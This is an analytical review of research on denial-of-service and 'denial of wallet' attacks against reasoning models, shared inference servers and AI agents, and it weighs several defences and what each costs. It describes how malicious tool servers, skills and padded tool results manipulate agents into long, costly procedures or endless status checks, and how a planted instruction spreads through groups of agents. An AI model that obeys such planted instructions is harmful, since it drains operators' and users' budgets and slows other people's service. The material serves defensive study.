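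The black-box version may also be hard to use on some services. Instead of gradients, it uses a statistical model to choose which string to try next. But the paper describes it as still scoring strings by the probabilities of particular words, and Li and colleagues note that popular services usually don't reveal those probabilities.

### Defences for a single request

The most reliable defence is an output cap, which limits the computation any request can use, whatever method the attacker uses. Miao and colleagues tested a cap of 8,192 tokens in a simulated service where one request in ten was an attack. Without the cap, the service had 2.2 requests in progress under ordinary traffic and 17.4 under attack. The cap reduced the number under attack to 6.2. But a cap also cuts off legitimate work. DeepSeek-R1's average answer to an AIME problem was more than twice as long as this cap.

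An operator can try to reduce the damage by setting a budget for reasoning or telling the model to reason briefly. Miao and colleagues tested two such instructions on the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model. The instructions cut the attacked answers on grade-school maths from 13,346 tokens to 7,809 and 5,088, which is still at least 12 times the normal length. Accuracy under attack fell from 70% to 25% and 35%. A more elaborate system that monitors the output budget cut the length to 6,698 tokens and left accuracy at 56%. Zhang and colleagues observe that most methods for shortening reasoning were designed to save money on ordinary requests, without attackers in mind.

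A perplexity filter examines the prompt before the model answers. Perplexity measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model, and gibberish scores high. Liu and colleagues combined such a filter with GPT-4o, used to judge whether each prompt was designed to cause excessive reasoning. Together they caught every Engorgio prompt, 10% of OverThink's and only 0.2% of ReasoningBomb's.

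The filters raised no false alarms on 130 harmless questions, but this is weak evidence that they would not flag legitimate requests. The researchers had set the perplexity threshold at the highest score among 100 of those questions, so none of those 100 could exceed it. Real users also send code, tables and badly typed text, which might score higher.

In Miao and colleagues' simulation, a perplexity filter reduced the number of requests in progress only from 17.4 to 11.0, even though Chatter Attack uses gibberish. The gibberish is only about 20 tokens long and is followed by a normal question, which may lower the prompt's overall perplexity score.

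Loop detection checks the answer for repetition. It is better suited to catching drift than overthinking, because a model that overthinks can restate the same idea in new words. Li and colleagues found that checking for repeated four-token sequences gave little protection against ThinkTrap. The detector also slowed the service from the start of the test because it had to inspect every answer.

In Miao and colleagues' test, a similar detector caught fewer than 5% of the attacks. The number of requests in progress still fell to 9.1, apparently because the operator blocked an account for ten minutes after three detections. An attacker with more accounts could replace the blocked ones.

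A language model can also judge whether an answer contains excessive reasoning. In Miao and colleagues' test, the judge missed up to 65.6% of attacks, and it examined answers only after the model had finished them, too late to save any computing. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o read just the first 2,000 tokens, so that the server could stop a bad answer early. It barely distinguished ReasoningBomb answers from answers to AIME problems, flagging 1.3% of the former and 1.1% of the latter.

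Miao and colleagues also tried ending answers early when they grew too long or contained too many expressions of doubt. The number of requests in progress rose to 26.0, higher than with no defence. They suggest that new attacks quickly used the freed capacity. But requests arrived at the same rate in every test, so by Little's law shorter answers should have meant fewer requests in progress. The increase may be a side effect of the method or chance variation between runs.

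### Which results hold on current models

Apart from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2025, Li and colleagues reported ThinkTrap to the companies whose models they had tested, and some of those companies may have changed their systems since.

The original sponge examples are now mainly of historical interest for chatbots. Li and colleagues explain that the attack on translation models depends on cross-attention, a component that today's chatbots lack. Engorgio had only modest effects in the later tests, and filters easily detect its prompts. OverThink still drew long answers from some of the strongest models of late 2025, although its results varied widely between models.

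These comparisons come from researchers who are promoting their own attacks and have little reason to get the best out of a rival method. Miao and colleagues did not test ReasoningBomb or ThinkTrap. Zhang and colleagues point out that the field has no standard evaluation, so each group chooses its own models, length limits and ordinary questions. Those choices can change a result several-fold, as they did for ReasoningBomb.

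The most consistent finding is that difficult problems make reasoning models write long answers. AIME problems and untrained puzzles produced answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens without any search or access to the model. The more advanced attacks made answers longer still, but by much less than their largest reported multiples suggest.

GPT-5 is a partial exception, using an average of 2,222 tokens on the three AIME problems and 6,783 on the ReasoningBomb puzzles, far fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers ran it at a medium reasoning setting, so the difference may come from that setting rather than resistance to attack. If so, an operator can reduce the number of tokens used on hostile puzzles by choosing a lower setting, but the model will also reason less about other users' hard questions.

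## Experiments on shared servers: whether one user can slow the others

A request that uses a lot of computing resources harms other users only if it makes them wait or takes memory their requests need. Three research teams have tested this on servers, and their results seem to conflict.

In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic. They took most of the computing time and roughly halved the server's throughput for ordinary users (the number of their requests it completed per minute). Li and colleagues report that five to ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute cut a server's throughput to about 1% of its original level. But when Wang and colleagues ran a server on which 50% to 75% of requests were hostile, other users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token.

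The tests differ in how the server handled requests, how much spare capacity it had and whether its memory filled up. The last row of the table shows a later test in which Wang and colleagues filled the server's memory on purpose.

| Test | Handling of requests | Load | Key-value cache | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb simulation | One at a time | No spare capacity | Plays no part | Ordinary throughput halves |
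| ThinkTrap, small server | Many at once, on general-purpose software | Far above capacity | Runs out | Requests fail or time out |
| Long answers only | Continuous batching | Some spare capacity | Does not fill | First token 3% to 5.7% later |
| Deliberate filling of the cache | Continuous batching | At the limit of memory | Full | First token up to about 740 times later |

### ReasoningBomb: a server that handles one request at a time

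Liu and colleagues modelled a simple service in which one copy of a model runs across eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and answers requests one at a time, in order of arrival. The ordinary traffic was 100 short factual questions. The researchers replaced up to 10% of these with ReasoningBomb puzzles and repeated the test with four caps on answer length.

A hostile request uses k times as much computing as an ordinary one. The formula for the attackers' share of computing, applied earlier to the highest cap, also gives k for the other three caps. All the figures in the table are for 10% hostile traffic.

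| Output cap (tokens) | Attackers' share of computing time | Implied k | Fall in ordinary throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 27.4% | 3.4 | 28.5% |
| 8,192 | 43.0% | 6.8 | 34.1% |
| 16,384 | 57.2% | 12.0 | 44.7% |
| 32,768 | 64.3% | 16.2 | 49.8% |

The answer lengths support these figures. In the main experiment, the puzzles also produced about 16 times as many tokens as the factual questions, though such a close match is partly luck if the simulated server ran only one model. The results with lower caps fit too. If ordinary answers averaged 1,158 tokens, as they did in that experiment, a k of 3.4 would mean hostile answers of about 3,900 tokens, so nearly all of them must have reached the 4,096-token cap. Computing time in the simulation was therefore roughly proportional to tokens, and the extra attention computation in long answers seems to have added little.

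When very little of the traffic is hostile, the result depends on individual puzzles. At 1% hostile traffic, the attackers' share was 20.7%, which implies a k of about 26. Only one request in a hundred was an attack, and its answer was probably longer than average.

The throughput figures fit less well. If a server is always busy and handles one request at a time, ordinary throughput should fall by the attackers' share of server time. It did at the lowest cap, but at the highest cap it fell by 49.8% instead of 64.3%. The main text describes a single server, but the results caption describes a pool of eight workers. With several workers, ordinary requests could finish on some while hostile ones occupied others, which might explain the smaller fall.

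The simulation leaves out batching, the main protection that modern servers have. Without hostile traffic, the eight GPUs completed only about nine short questions a minute, or one every seven seconds. A puzzle that takes 16 times as long occupies the server for nearly two minutes, and everyone behind it in the queue has to wait. The server also seems to have had no spare capacity, since even 1% hostile traffic reduced ordinary throughput. The result is best read as describing a saturated server without batching.

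### ThinkTrap: far more work than the server could do

Li and colleagues attacked a real but small server. They ran an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model on four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards, using Transformers, a general-purpose library that lacks much of the scheduling in dedicated serving software.

The researchers sent 100 hostile prompts at a rate of ten a minute, with answers capped at 32,768 tokens. They estimated that each prompt added about four minutes of computation, so each minute of the attack added about 40 minutes of work. Memory also ran short, as use on the busiest card rose from at most 4 gigabytes to 8. After the 80th prompt, many requests failed or timed out. The server partly recovered but stayed very slow until it crashed again.

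The tests with shorter caps show how little capacity this server had. Capping answers at 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. The server still slowed down significantly with a cap of 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and only a cap of 128 tokens kept it stable. Ten honest users a minute asking for a few paragraphs each would probably have overloaded it too. The test shows that the server broke down, but the researchers describe no ordinary requests in it, so it doesn't measure how much longer other users would have waited.

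The second test, which is more convincing, ran a 70-billion-weight model on eight Ascend 910B processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each, using dedicated serving software called MindIE. Protected only by a repetition detector, this server also collapsed after dozens of hostile prompts. MindIE processed requests in order of arrival, so the cause could have been long answers blocking the queue, a full cache, or both. The paper's introduction attributes the most severe results, including the fall in throughput to 1%, to a larger server with 16 Ascend processors, but its detailed results come from the two smaller servers.

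### Why continuous batching protects other users

Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on one Nvidia L40S GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. They used vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program that came out of Kwon and colleagues' work on managing the key-value cache. The server handled up to 16 requests at a time. The hostile requests came from LoopLLM, the attack that steers a model into repeating itself.

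With continuous batching, a hostile request with a very long answer holds one of the 16 places. Short requests keep entering and leaving through the other 15. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that the average extra wait for a first token is at most:

time to read the hostile prompt / number of places

If reading the prompt takes 100 milliseconds, the extra wait is at most 6.25 milliseconds, however long the answer is.

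This limit holds only if the server has spare memory and its utilisation stays below 1 − 1/16, or about 94%. Sixteen endless answers running at once would fill every place, and no other user's request could start until one finished.

Ordinary users' answers arrived a little more slowly. The average gap between tokens grew by 5 milliseconds, or about 7%, because the hostile answers kept adding to the cache that the GPU reads on each pass. The researchers confirmed this by timing individual GPU operations. The one that reads the cache took longer as the cache grew, while others took the same time as before.

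Batching also means that the share of computing that hostile requests use no longer determines how long other users wait. In the ReasoningBomb simulation, the server could not work on other requests while it processed a hostile one. In a batch, each pass also generates tokens for ordinary requests, even if hostile requests account for most of the tokens.

Attacks that merely lengthen answers can delay other users when there are enough long answers to fill the server's cache memory. In a second set of tests by Wang and colleagues, LoopLLM raised the average wait for a first token on Qwen3-8B from 0.15 seconds to 1.80. ExtendAttack, which makes a model work through tedious decoding steps, raised it from 0.13 seconds to 10.55 on Google's Gemma3-12B. In both cases the server ran out of cache memory and evicted requests more than a thousand times. Engorgio caused no evictions and no delay. These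 results suggest that Wang and colleagues are too broad in concluding that such attacks are largely ineffective against modern servers.

### Filling the shared cache

Wang and colleagues designed their own attack, Fill and Squeeze, to exploit this weakness. The attack first fills the cache that all users share, then keeps it nearly full.

A full cache delays new requests through head-of-line blocking. By default, vLLM starts waiting requests in order of arrival. If the first one does not fit in the free memory, vLLM does not check whether a smaller one further back would fit. Suppose the cache has room for 1,000 more tokens and the first request in the queue needs 1,500. Ten requests of 100 tokens each further back would all fit together, but they have to wait for the first one to start.

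Requests that are already running can slow down too, because each new token needs more memory. When none is left, vLLM evicts a running request, usually the one it admitted most recently, and puts it at the front of the queue, which is called preemption. Recent versions of vLLM discard the evicted request's cached data, so to resume it the server has to reprocess the prompt and everything generated so far. If the cache then fills up again, the server may have to evict another request. An attacker who keeps the cache near its limit can trigger this repeatedly with a few extra tokens, forcing the server to reprocess entire conversations.

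The attacker can't see how full the cache is, but can estimate it from the gaps between tokens in their own streamed answers, because a fuller cache makes every pass slower. Wang and colleagues trained a small prediction program on a copy of the server to make this estimate. The attack uses the estimate to decide when to send more work and when to hold back, partly so that the server does not evict the attacker's own requests.

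The attack works better with both stages. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, the full attack raised the average wait to 12.12 seconds, while filling the cache without any feedback raised it to 3.57 seconds. Sending only the small requests meant for the second stage caused no evictions or delay and cost more than the full attack.

### How large the delays were

The main tests ran on one L40S GPU. These are the results with plain-language prompts that ask for long answers, averaged over five runs:

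| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal wait for first token | 0.15 s | 0.13 s | 0.08 s |
| Average wait under attack | 11.05 s | 97.83 s | 5.31 s |
| Wait exceeded by the slowest 1% | 400 s | 168 s | 110 s |
| Normal gap between tokens | 35 ms | 68 ms | 38 ms |
| Average gap under attack | 194 ms | 244 ms | 90 ms |
| Hostile requests | 180 | 302 | 321 |
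| Cost of the attack | $0.75 | $0.67 | $0.95 |

Waits were distributed differently on the two models. On Qwen3-8B, one user in a hundred waited more than about 400 seconds. Those users alone account for at least 4 seconds of the 11-second average, so a typical wait was probably much shorter than the average. On Gemma3-12B, the slowest 1% waited less than twice as long as the average, so long waits must have been common.

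At Wang and colleagues' example price of $1.50 per million output tokens, 75 cents buys at most 500,000 tokens, or fewer than 2,800 for each of the 180 requests on Qwen3-8B. That is less than a quarter of the length of the average answer to an AIME problem in Liu and colleagues' tests. The attack keeps many moderately long answers in memory at once, so no single request has to look unusual. More effective prompts, from ExtendAttack, made the attack cheaper: the average wait on Qwen3-8B reached 35.95 seconds with 73 requests, for 42 cents.

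When Wang and colleagues replayed patterns of real traffic, the attack cost about 40% less at busy times, because other users' requests had already filled part of the cache. The attack also increased waiting times by a larger factor for users with short questions. On Qwen3-8B, the wait for a first token grew 76-fold when the other users sent short instructions and 41-fold when they held long conversations.

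The results depend heavily on the serving software. SGLang, another open-source program, reserves memory for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request, so it can start refusing requests while it still has free memory. With Gemma3-12B, Engorgio had no effect on the first token under vLLM but delayed it to an average of 201 seconds under SGLang. LoopLLM delayed it to 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds for Fill and Squeeze. An attacker could therefore cause long delays on SGLang without monitoring the cache.

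Adding GPUs made the attack less effective. Wang and colleagues kept the attack's strength fixed and split the model across two, four and then eight L40S GPUs. The delays were much smaller with four GPUs than with two, and with eight the attack failed. The extra memory explains much of this. An 8-billion-weight model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If the server may use 90% of its memory, one GPU has roughly 27 gigabytes left for the cache and eight have about 330, or 12 times as much. But since the attack's strength did not change, the test doesn't show how much stronger it would have to be to fill the larger cache.

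### Defences and what they cost honest users

The attack depends on vLLM's default settings, in which all users share one pool of memory, the server admits requests in strict order, and answers stream token by token. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any one of five changes to these settings would weaken the attack.

A memory quota limits how much of the cache one customer can hold, and a quota well below the total stops any single customer from filling it. The operator has to apply the quota to the person or company behind the accounts, because an attacker can open several accounts. An honest customer with a very long document may also hit the quota while some of the cache is unused. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for AI computers that organisations run on their own premises, divides the cache first between departments and then between individual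 sessions. An employer can do this because it knows who its users are, whereas a public service that accepts anyone with an email address knows much less about them.

Fair queueing gives priority to users who have recently received less service. Li and colleagues tested a version on their eight-processor server. Each request could generate 1,024 tokens in a turn, after which the server saved its progress and moved it behind the other waiting requests. This kept the service running when a single user attacked it. But a legitimate answer of 20,000 tokens would return to the queue 19 times, and long tasks such as mathematical problems slowed down significantly. The queue also became congested when several hostile users attacked together. Wang and colleagues add that fair queueing does not fully solve the memory problem, because requests that are already running still hold their cached data and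 slow token generation for everyone.

Skip-ahead admission lets the server pass over a request that does not fit in the free memory and start a smaller one behind it, which removes head-of-line blocking. People with large requests may then wait a long time while smaller ones keep taking the free memory. An attacker could also fill that memory with small requests. Wang and colleagues suggest a related change, in which the server evicts the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one. This would evict many hostile requests, but also those of honest users with long documents.

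Output caps limit how much computation and cache a request can use. Wang and colleagues saw the benefit in tests of Llama-3.1-8B, which was limited to 8,192 tokens and tended to end its answers early. Fill and Squeeze did not delay the model's first token, although the gap between tokens still grew from 32 to 54 milliseconds. Because a strict cap also cuts off legitimate work, Wang and colleagues doubt that operators will accept one while they compete to offer longer inputs and outputs.

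With buffered streaming, the server sends text in larger pieces, which hides the timing signal that the attacker uses to estimate memory. Users would see their answers appear in bursts, which matters little for an essay but could disrupt a spoken conversation. Buffering makes the attack less efficient but does not stop it, since the version that filled the cache without feedback still raised the average wait from 0.15 to 3.57 seconds.

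Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers typically cap the tokens in each request, often at 16,000 to 32,000 for reasoning models. Li and colleagues cite ten requests a minute as a common limit.

It is not publicly known whether the large providers also use memory quotas, fair queueing or skip-ahead admission. According to *A Biophysically-Inspired Feedback Controller for Multi-Class Cache Fairness* (2026), the standard open-source systems vLLM and SGLang have no setting for sharing the cache fairly between classes of users. But a large provider can modify this software or write its own, so the missing setting is weak evidence of how well its service would resist such slowdowns.

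### From one test server to thousands of processors

A large AI service typically runs many copies of a model, each on its own group of processors. Each copy has a limited cache and needs a rule for what to do when the cache is full. Researchers can therefore use a small test server to find weaknesses that a large service may share, but not to measure how much traffic an attacker would need to exploit them across the whole service.

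Suppose a service runs 1,000 servers like the one with Qwen3-8B, and its load balancer spreads requests evenly. An attacker would need about 180,000 requests, costing $750, to affect all of them equally. The attacker could easily afford this, but the operator would be much more likely to notice that many requests, and per-account limits would force the attacker to use many accounts. The operator could also send traffic away from overloaded servers or start new ones. However, an attacker who overloaded just a few servers could still delay the users whose requests went there.

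Working with an industry partner, Wang and colleagues observed a live commercial service running a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs for each copy. They tested only whether they could estimate the memory in use from the timing of tokens, and did not attack the service. Their program picked the correct memory level out of ten 87% of the time on the laboratory server and 77% of the time on one copy of the commercial model. When a load balancer alternated between two copies, accuracy fell to 68%.

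The timing signal therefore persists outside the laboratory, though it would probably weaken further with hundreds of copies. But the cache was never more than 63% full, even during the busiest period observed. An attacker would have had to fill at least the remaining 37% before any head-of-line blocking began, and the study did not test whether the operator would have allowed that.

In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), Gu, Gao and colleagues argue that whether a system fails depends not only on how much the model's workload increases, but also on spare capacity, existing limits, whether delays build up, which resources users share and what the system does when an answer is late. Most of these factors are specific to each service, and outsiders can rarely measure them. Wang and colleagues ran all their active attacks on a single machine with at most eight GPUs.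 They did not test models split across several machines or speculative decoding, in which a server drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. Either could change both the timing signal and the way memory fills.

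## Experiments on agents: long chains of tool calls and runaway bills

An output cap limits the length of one answer, but an agent may call the model dozens of times during a single task. After each call, the program that runs the agent (the host) carries out the tool request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model rereads it all before choosing the next step, and the model provider charges for that reading every time.

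### How an agent's bill grows

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this growth. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds T tokens, the model's input over N calls is:

total input = N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

Suppose the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. The last row uses the earlier example price of $0.50 per million input tokens.

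| | 10 calls | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the first prompt | 20,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |
| Rereading earlier steps | 45,000 tokens | 780,000 tokens |
| Total input | 65,000 tokens | 860,000 tokens |
| Cost | 3 cents | 43 cents |

A task with four times as many calls needs 13 times as much input. If an attacker padded the tool results so that each step added 5,000 tokens, the agent would read almost 4 million tokens during the 40-call task, which would cost about $2. With a cap of 16,384 tokens per answer, the agent could still write 655,000 tokens over 40 calls.

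Some things slow this growth. A model can read only so much text at once, and the last call in the padded example would already contain 197,000 tokens. Some hosts shorten old results. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed and cached.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues observed the rereading directly in a small test. They added 400 tokens of padding to the results of a document search. When they padded only the first result, the agent read 404 to 407 extra tokens on each of the three later calls. When they padded every result, the excess grew with each call, from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent found the right document every time, so a user who checked only the answer would not have noticed the extra tokens.

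### A tool that gives the right answer slowly

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets anyone publish a tool server. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary MCP servers into malicious ones by changing only the text that the model reads. The malicious server presents a simple request as a procedure with several stages. At each stage, the agent has to send long filler text, and the server rejects shortened versions. After the last stage, the server returns the same result that the original server would have returned immediately.

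The attacker does not change the user's question, the agent's software or the model. The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search to find effective wording. This method tries small edits and spends more trials on the promising ones.

The experiments covered six models on two sets of tool-use tasks, ToolBench (261 questions) and BFCL (203 questions), with a cap of 16,384 tokens per answer. An attack counted as successful only if the agent went through the long procedure and still answered correctly. The figures are average output tokens per question on BFCL.

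| Model | Normal | Under attack | Increase | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658-fold | 78% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436-fold | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395-fold | 94% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174-fold | 83% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95-fold | 92% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88-fold | 83% |

On ToolBench, every model averaged more than 61,000 tokens under attack, and the smallest increase was 66-fold. Mistral Large's 658-fold increase is so high mainly because the model normally needed only 87 tokens. The paper describes this increase as a rise in cost per query, but it measures output tokens. Seed-32B produced the most tokens under attack, but its increase was one of the smallest.

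Energy use rose 100- to 560-fold. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, it rose 561-fold, from 5.6 watt-hours to 3,159, while output tokens rose 315-fold. Energy use probably rose more than output tokens partly because the model had to reprocess the growing conversation.

The attack also slowed other work on the same eight-GPU server. When 25 attacked queries ran at once, peak use of the key-value cache rose from typically below 1% to between 35% and 74%, and an ordinary workload running alongside them produced about half as many tokens per second. The cache never filled, so the slowdown probably came from sharing the processors with long requests rather than from the head-of-line blocking that Fill and Squeeze causes.

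Most of the effect came from the staged procedure. A hand-written malicious server, without any search, produced averages of 33,000 to 71,000 tokens. The search mainly made the attack more reliable, raising the success rate for Qwen-3-32B on ToolBench from 51% to 81%. OverThink, the earlier attack that plants decoy problems, produced at most about 15,400 tokens, even when repeated over six tool calls.

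However, Zhou and colleagues ran all their experiments in a simulator with prepared tool results, on tasks that needed only one tool. A deployed agent has a much longer starting prompt and more ways to avoid a tedious procedure.

### Smaller multiples in a deployed agent

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar procedure in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Users extend OpenClaw by installing skills, which are written instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with a small program attached. The researchers installed a malicious skill in their own copy and paid for commercial models. The table shows the strongest version of the basic attack, with costs at list prices.

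| Model | Normal input tokens | Under attack | Increase | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4-fold | 2 cents to 29 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1-fold | 19 cents to $1.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9-fold | 0.8 cents to 2.3 cents |

These increases are far below 658-fold, partly because an ordinary OpenClaw request is already expensive. The host sends its system instructions, tool descriptions and installed skills with every call. The agents could also write a short script to produce the filler text instead of generating it token by token. Gemini wrote fewer than 1,300 tokens in total, so nearly all of its extra cost came from processing the same input repeatedly.

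The actual bills were probably lower than the costs in the table, which don't include the discount for cached input. About 91% of Gemini's input under attack came from the provider's cache. The normal requests were also only comparable to the attacked tasks, not identical. Claude's run used the most tokens and never returned the expected result.

A malicious skill can remain a problem after the first task, because OpenClaw puts every enabled skill's instructions into the prompt, even for unrelated requests. How soon a user notices the attack depends on the interface. A chat window may show the repeated tool calls, and a terminal may show only short progress messages. With a scheduled task, the user may see nothing until the bill arrives.

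Delay can matter as much as money. *OTora*, a paper on slowing agents by making them reason for longer, reports up to ten times as many reasoning tokens in shopping, email and operating-system agents, with almost no change in accuracy. It points out that an agent that takes minutes to complete a simple step in an online purchase is of little use to the shopper, even when it gets the step right.

### Keeping the agent from stopping

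In their main experiments, Zhang, Xia and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken over a remote tool the operator had already approved. The attacker could change the tool's results, for example by padding them and suggesting that the agent fetch another page. The 243 runs covered six model families and included ordinary runs for comparison. The highest total input was 14,293 times the size of the first prompt.

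That ratio exaggerates the harm, because ordinary tasks also reread their history. Even without an attack, the 40-call task in the example above reads 430 times the length of its first prompt. The dollar figures are more informative. Attacked sessions cost 82 cents on average and at most $3.40, while ordinary sessions cost 1.4 cents on average and at most 2.5 cents.

But the ordinary sessions involved a different task. Among sessions that lasted four turns, the attacked ones cost between 12% less and 31% more than the ordinary ones. This suggests that most of the damage comes from keeping the agent working longer, and much less from padding individual results.

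An attacker can even do this with a tool that always returns accurate results. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that software companies offer to business customers on subscription. The attacker is a customer who submits a tool that reports the status of a background process, then asks the agent to confirm that the process has finished before ending the task. On a busy system the process may never finish because new updates keep arriving, so the agent keeps checking after it has completed the real task.

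In one test, the agent had to create a channel for a team and post a message. It normally needed five tool calls, but under attack it made 200, the most the test allowed. Across four models and five sets of business tasks, the geometric mean increase was about tenfold. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 19-fold and Claude Sonnet 5 fourfold. The largest increase was 94-fold, when Sonnet 5 went from 29 requests to about 2,700 in a simulated collection of everyday apps.

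Many of these runs ended only when they hit a limit, so the multiples partly reflect the limits the researchers chose. Yu and colleagues also selected the tasks and simulated the endless updates. When they stopped the updates, the same tool and request needed only five calls, including one status check. An honest customer could cause the same loop by accident.

### Filling the agent's own machine

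Agents also use memory and disk space on the server that runs them. Luo, Dai and colleagues (*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, USENIX Security 2026) searched 20 popular open-source agents for ways to exhaust these resources and found 36 flaws in 16 of them. Their program, AgentDoS, first examines the source code to find where an agent stores data and when it deletes it. It then uses a language model to write ordinary-looking requests and refines those that use the most memory or disk space.

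One agent limited each download to 30 seconds and each chat to about ten turns, but never deleted the files. An attacker could open new chats and repeat the download until the disk was full. Another agent loaded web pages into memory and would fetch the same huge page as often as a user asked.

The researchers gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required, often 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk, and prepared test files of about 30 gigabytes. A larger server would take longer to fill, but a flaw that lets files accumulate indefinitely will eventually fill any disk. The developers confirmed several of the problems.

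Luo and colleagues argue that attacks on the model are unlikely to make an agent unavailable to other users, because large model providers isolate their customers from one another. The agent's server may therefore be an easier target. An attacker can also fill the server almost to its limit and stop, so that the next request from an ordinary user triggers the crash and appears to be to blame.

Attacks can also spread through groups of agents, because one agent's output becomes another's input. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) planted an instruction that made an agent repeat itself and pass the instruction on. In groups of ten agents that shared their messages, it blocked 30% to 92% of the agents, depending on the model and the software. A cruder instruction blocked 31% to 64%. These tests used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and older models, so they are weak evidence about current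 agents.

### Denial of wallet: who pays

The idea behind denial of wallet predates language models. In 2008 the security writer Hoff described attacks on cloud customers' budgets as "economic denial of sustainability", in a post cited by *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025). PortSwigger's *Attackers look to drain their victims’ cloud computing resources* traces the phrase "denial of wallet" to a Twitter user in 2013. Kelly and colleagues also count click fraud, in which fake clicks run up advertising costs, as a forerunner.

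The attack became more practical with serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a developer's small programs on demand and charges for the running time. A flood of traffic that would crash an ordinary server makes a serverless application scale up, and its owner pays for the extra running time. In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) define the attack as deliberately and continually triggering such programs to exhaust the victim's finances. They knew of no publicly recorded case at the time.

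With agents, the loss falls on different people under different pricing schemes:

| Pricing scheme | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent's operator pays per token | The operator, while the model provider earns more |
| The user pays a flat fee with a quota | The provider at first, then the user once the quota runs out |
| A software company sells the agent by subscription and buys tokens | The software company |
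| The customer pays only for completed tasks | The software company, which also pays for failed attempts |
| The operator runs its own model | The operator, through electricity and lost capacity |

A malicious tool is especially cheap for the attacker because the victims' own requests trigger it. At the average cost per session in Zhang, Xia and colleagues' tests, 10,000 sessions a day using a compromised tool would cost about $8,200, compared with $140 for ordinary sessions. An OverServe attacker, by contrast, needs a subscription and has to send the requests. The attack makes financial sense only as sabotage, since the attacker does not receive the money the victim loses.

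### Limits and the legitimate tasks they stop

A budget per task is the surest way to limit the bill, although the operator still pays for the call that crosses the limit. In one test by Zhang, Xia and colleagues that had no alarm for sudden growth, an attack cost 12.7 cents before a 10-cent budget stopped it. But an attack that uses up the budget also leaves the user without a result. PortSwigger quotes the security organisation OWASP making the same point about serverless computing, where a spending limit protects the owner's money by taking the service offline.

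Zhang, Xia and colleagues combined the budget with limits on prompt size, sudden growth and tool calls. Together these stopped all 41 recorded attacks on which the researchers tested them. They also kept the cost of seven constructed attacks, most of which avoided the alarm for sudden growth, below 11 cents each. The researchers then measured how often particular limits interrupted legitimate work:

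| Limit | Legitimate tasks stopped |
|---|---|
| Alarm for sudden growth in the conversation | 2 of 1,050 |
| At most five tool-using turns in a row | 60 of 60 tasks with 8 to 12 steps |
| Step limit that applies only if the conversation grows quickly, plus a 10-cent budget | 7 of the same 60, all because of the budget |
| Fixed 10-cent budget alone | 9 of 24 |
| Budget that rises to 13 or 16 cents after verified progress | 0 of 24 |

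A low, fixed step limit is a poor fit for long tasks. The fixed budget stopped all nine tasks after they had passed nine of their ten milestones, so the operator paid for most of the work and got no result. The rising budget did better, but it also allowed more spending, and the test can't separate the effect of the rising limit from that of the extra money. An agent that works for hours would need far more than 10 cents, so operators should expect different rates with their own tasks and limits.

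Zhou and colleagues found that token and call limits reduced the cost of their attack but didn't prevent it, because the malicious server used up whatever the limits allowed. Limits on repeated calls might stop OverServe's endless status checks, but they could also interrupt an agent with a legitimate reason to wait for a slow process. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the updates stopped after ten changes and the agent finished normally after 37 calls, so a limit of 30 would have interrupted it. A host could avoid the problem by checking the status with ordinary code and calling the model only when something changes.

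Shortening an agent's history reduces the cost of each step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues found that keeping all the raw tool results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. When tasks needed earlier results, agents with summaries completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. Agents whose hosts deleted the old results completed only 2 of 12 with each provider.

Vetting tools before installation helps against crude attacks, but five scanners flagged none of the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues submitted, and the best of four research detectors flagged six. This is unsurprising, since each tool was harmless by itself. Vetting also can't protect an operator if an attacker later takes control of an approved tool. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, monitors that look for harmful content flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

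Limits on files are a simpler way to protect the agent's own machine. After Luo and colleagues reported a flaw in AutoGPT, its developers capped each download at 100 megabytes and each task's folder at 1 gigabyte, and made the software delete the folder afterwards. An agent reviewing a large body of literature could still exceed those limits.

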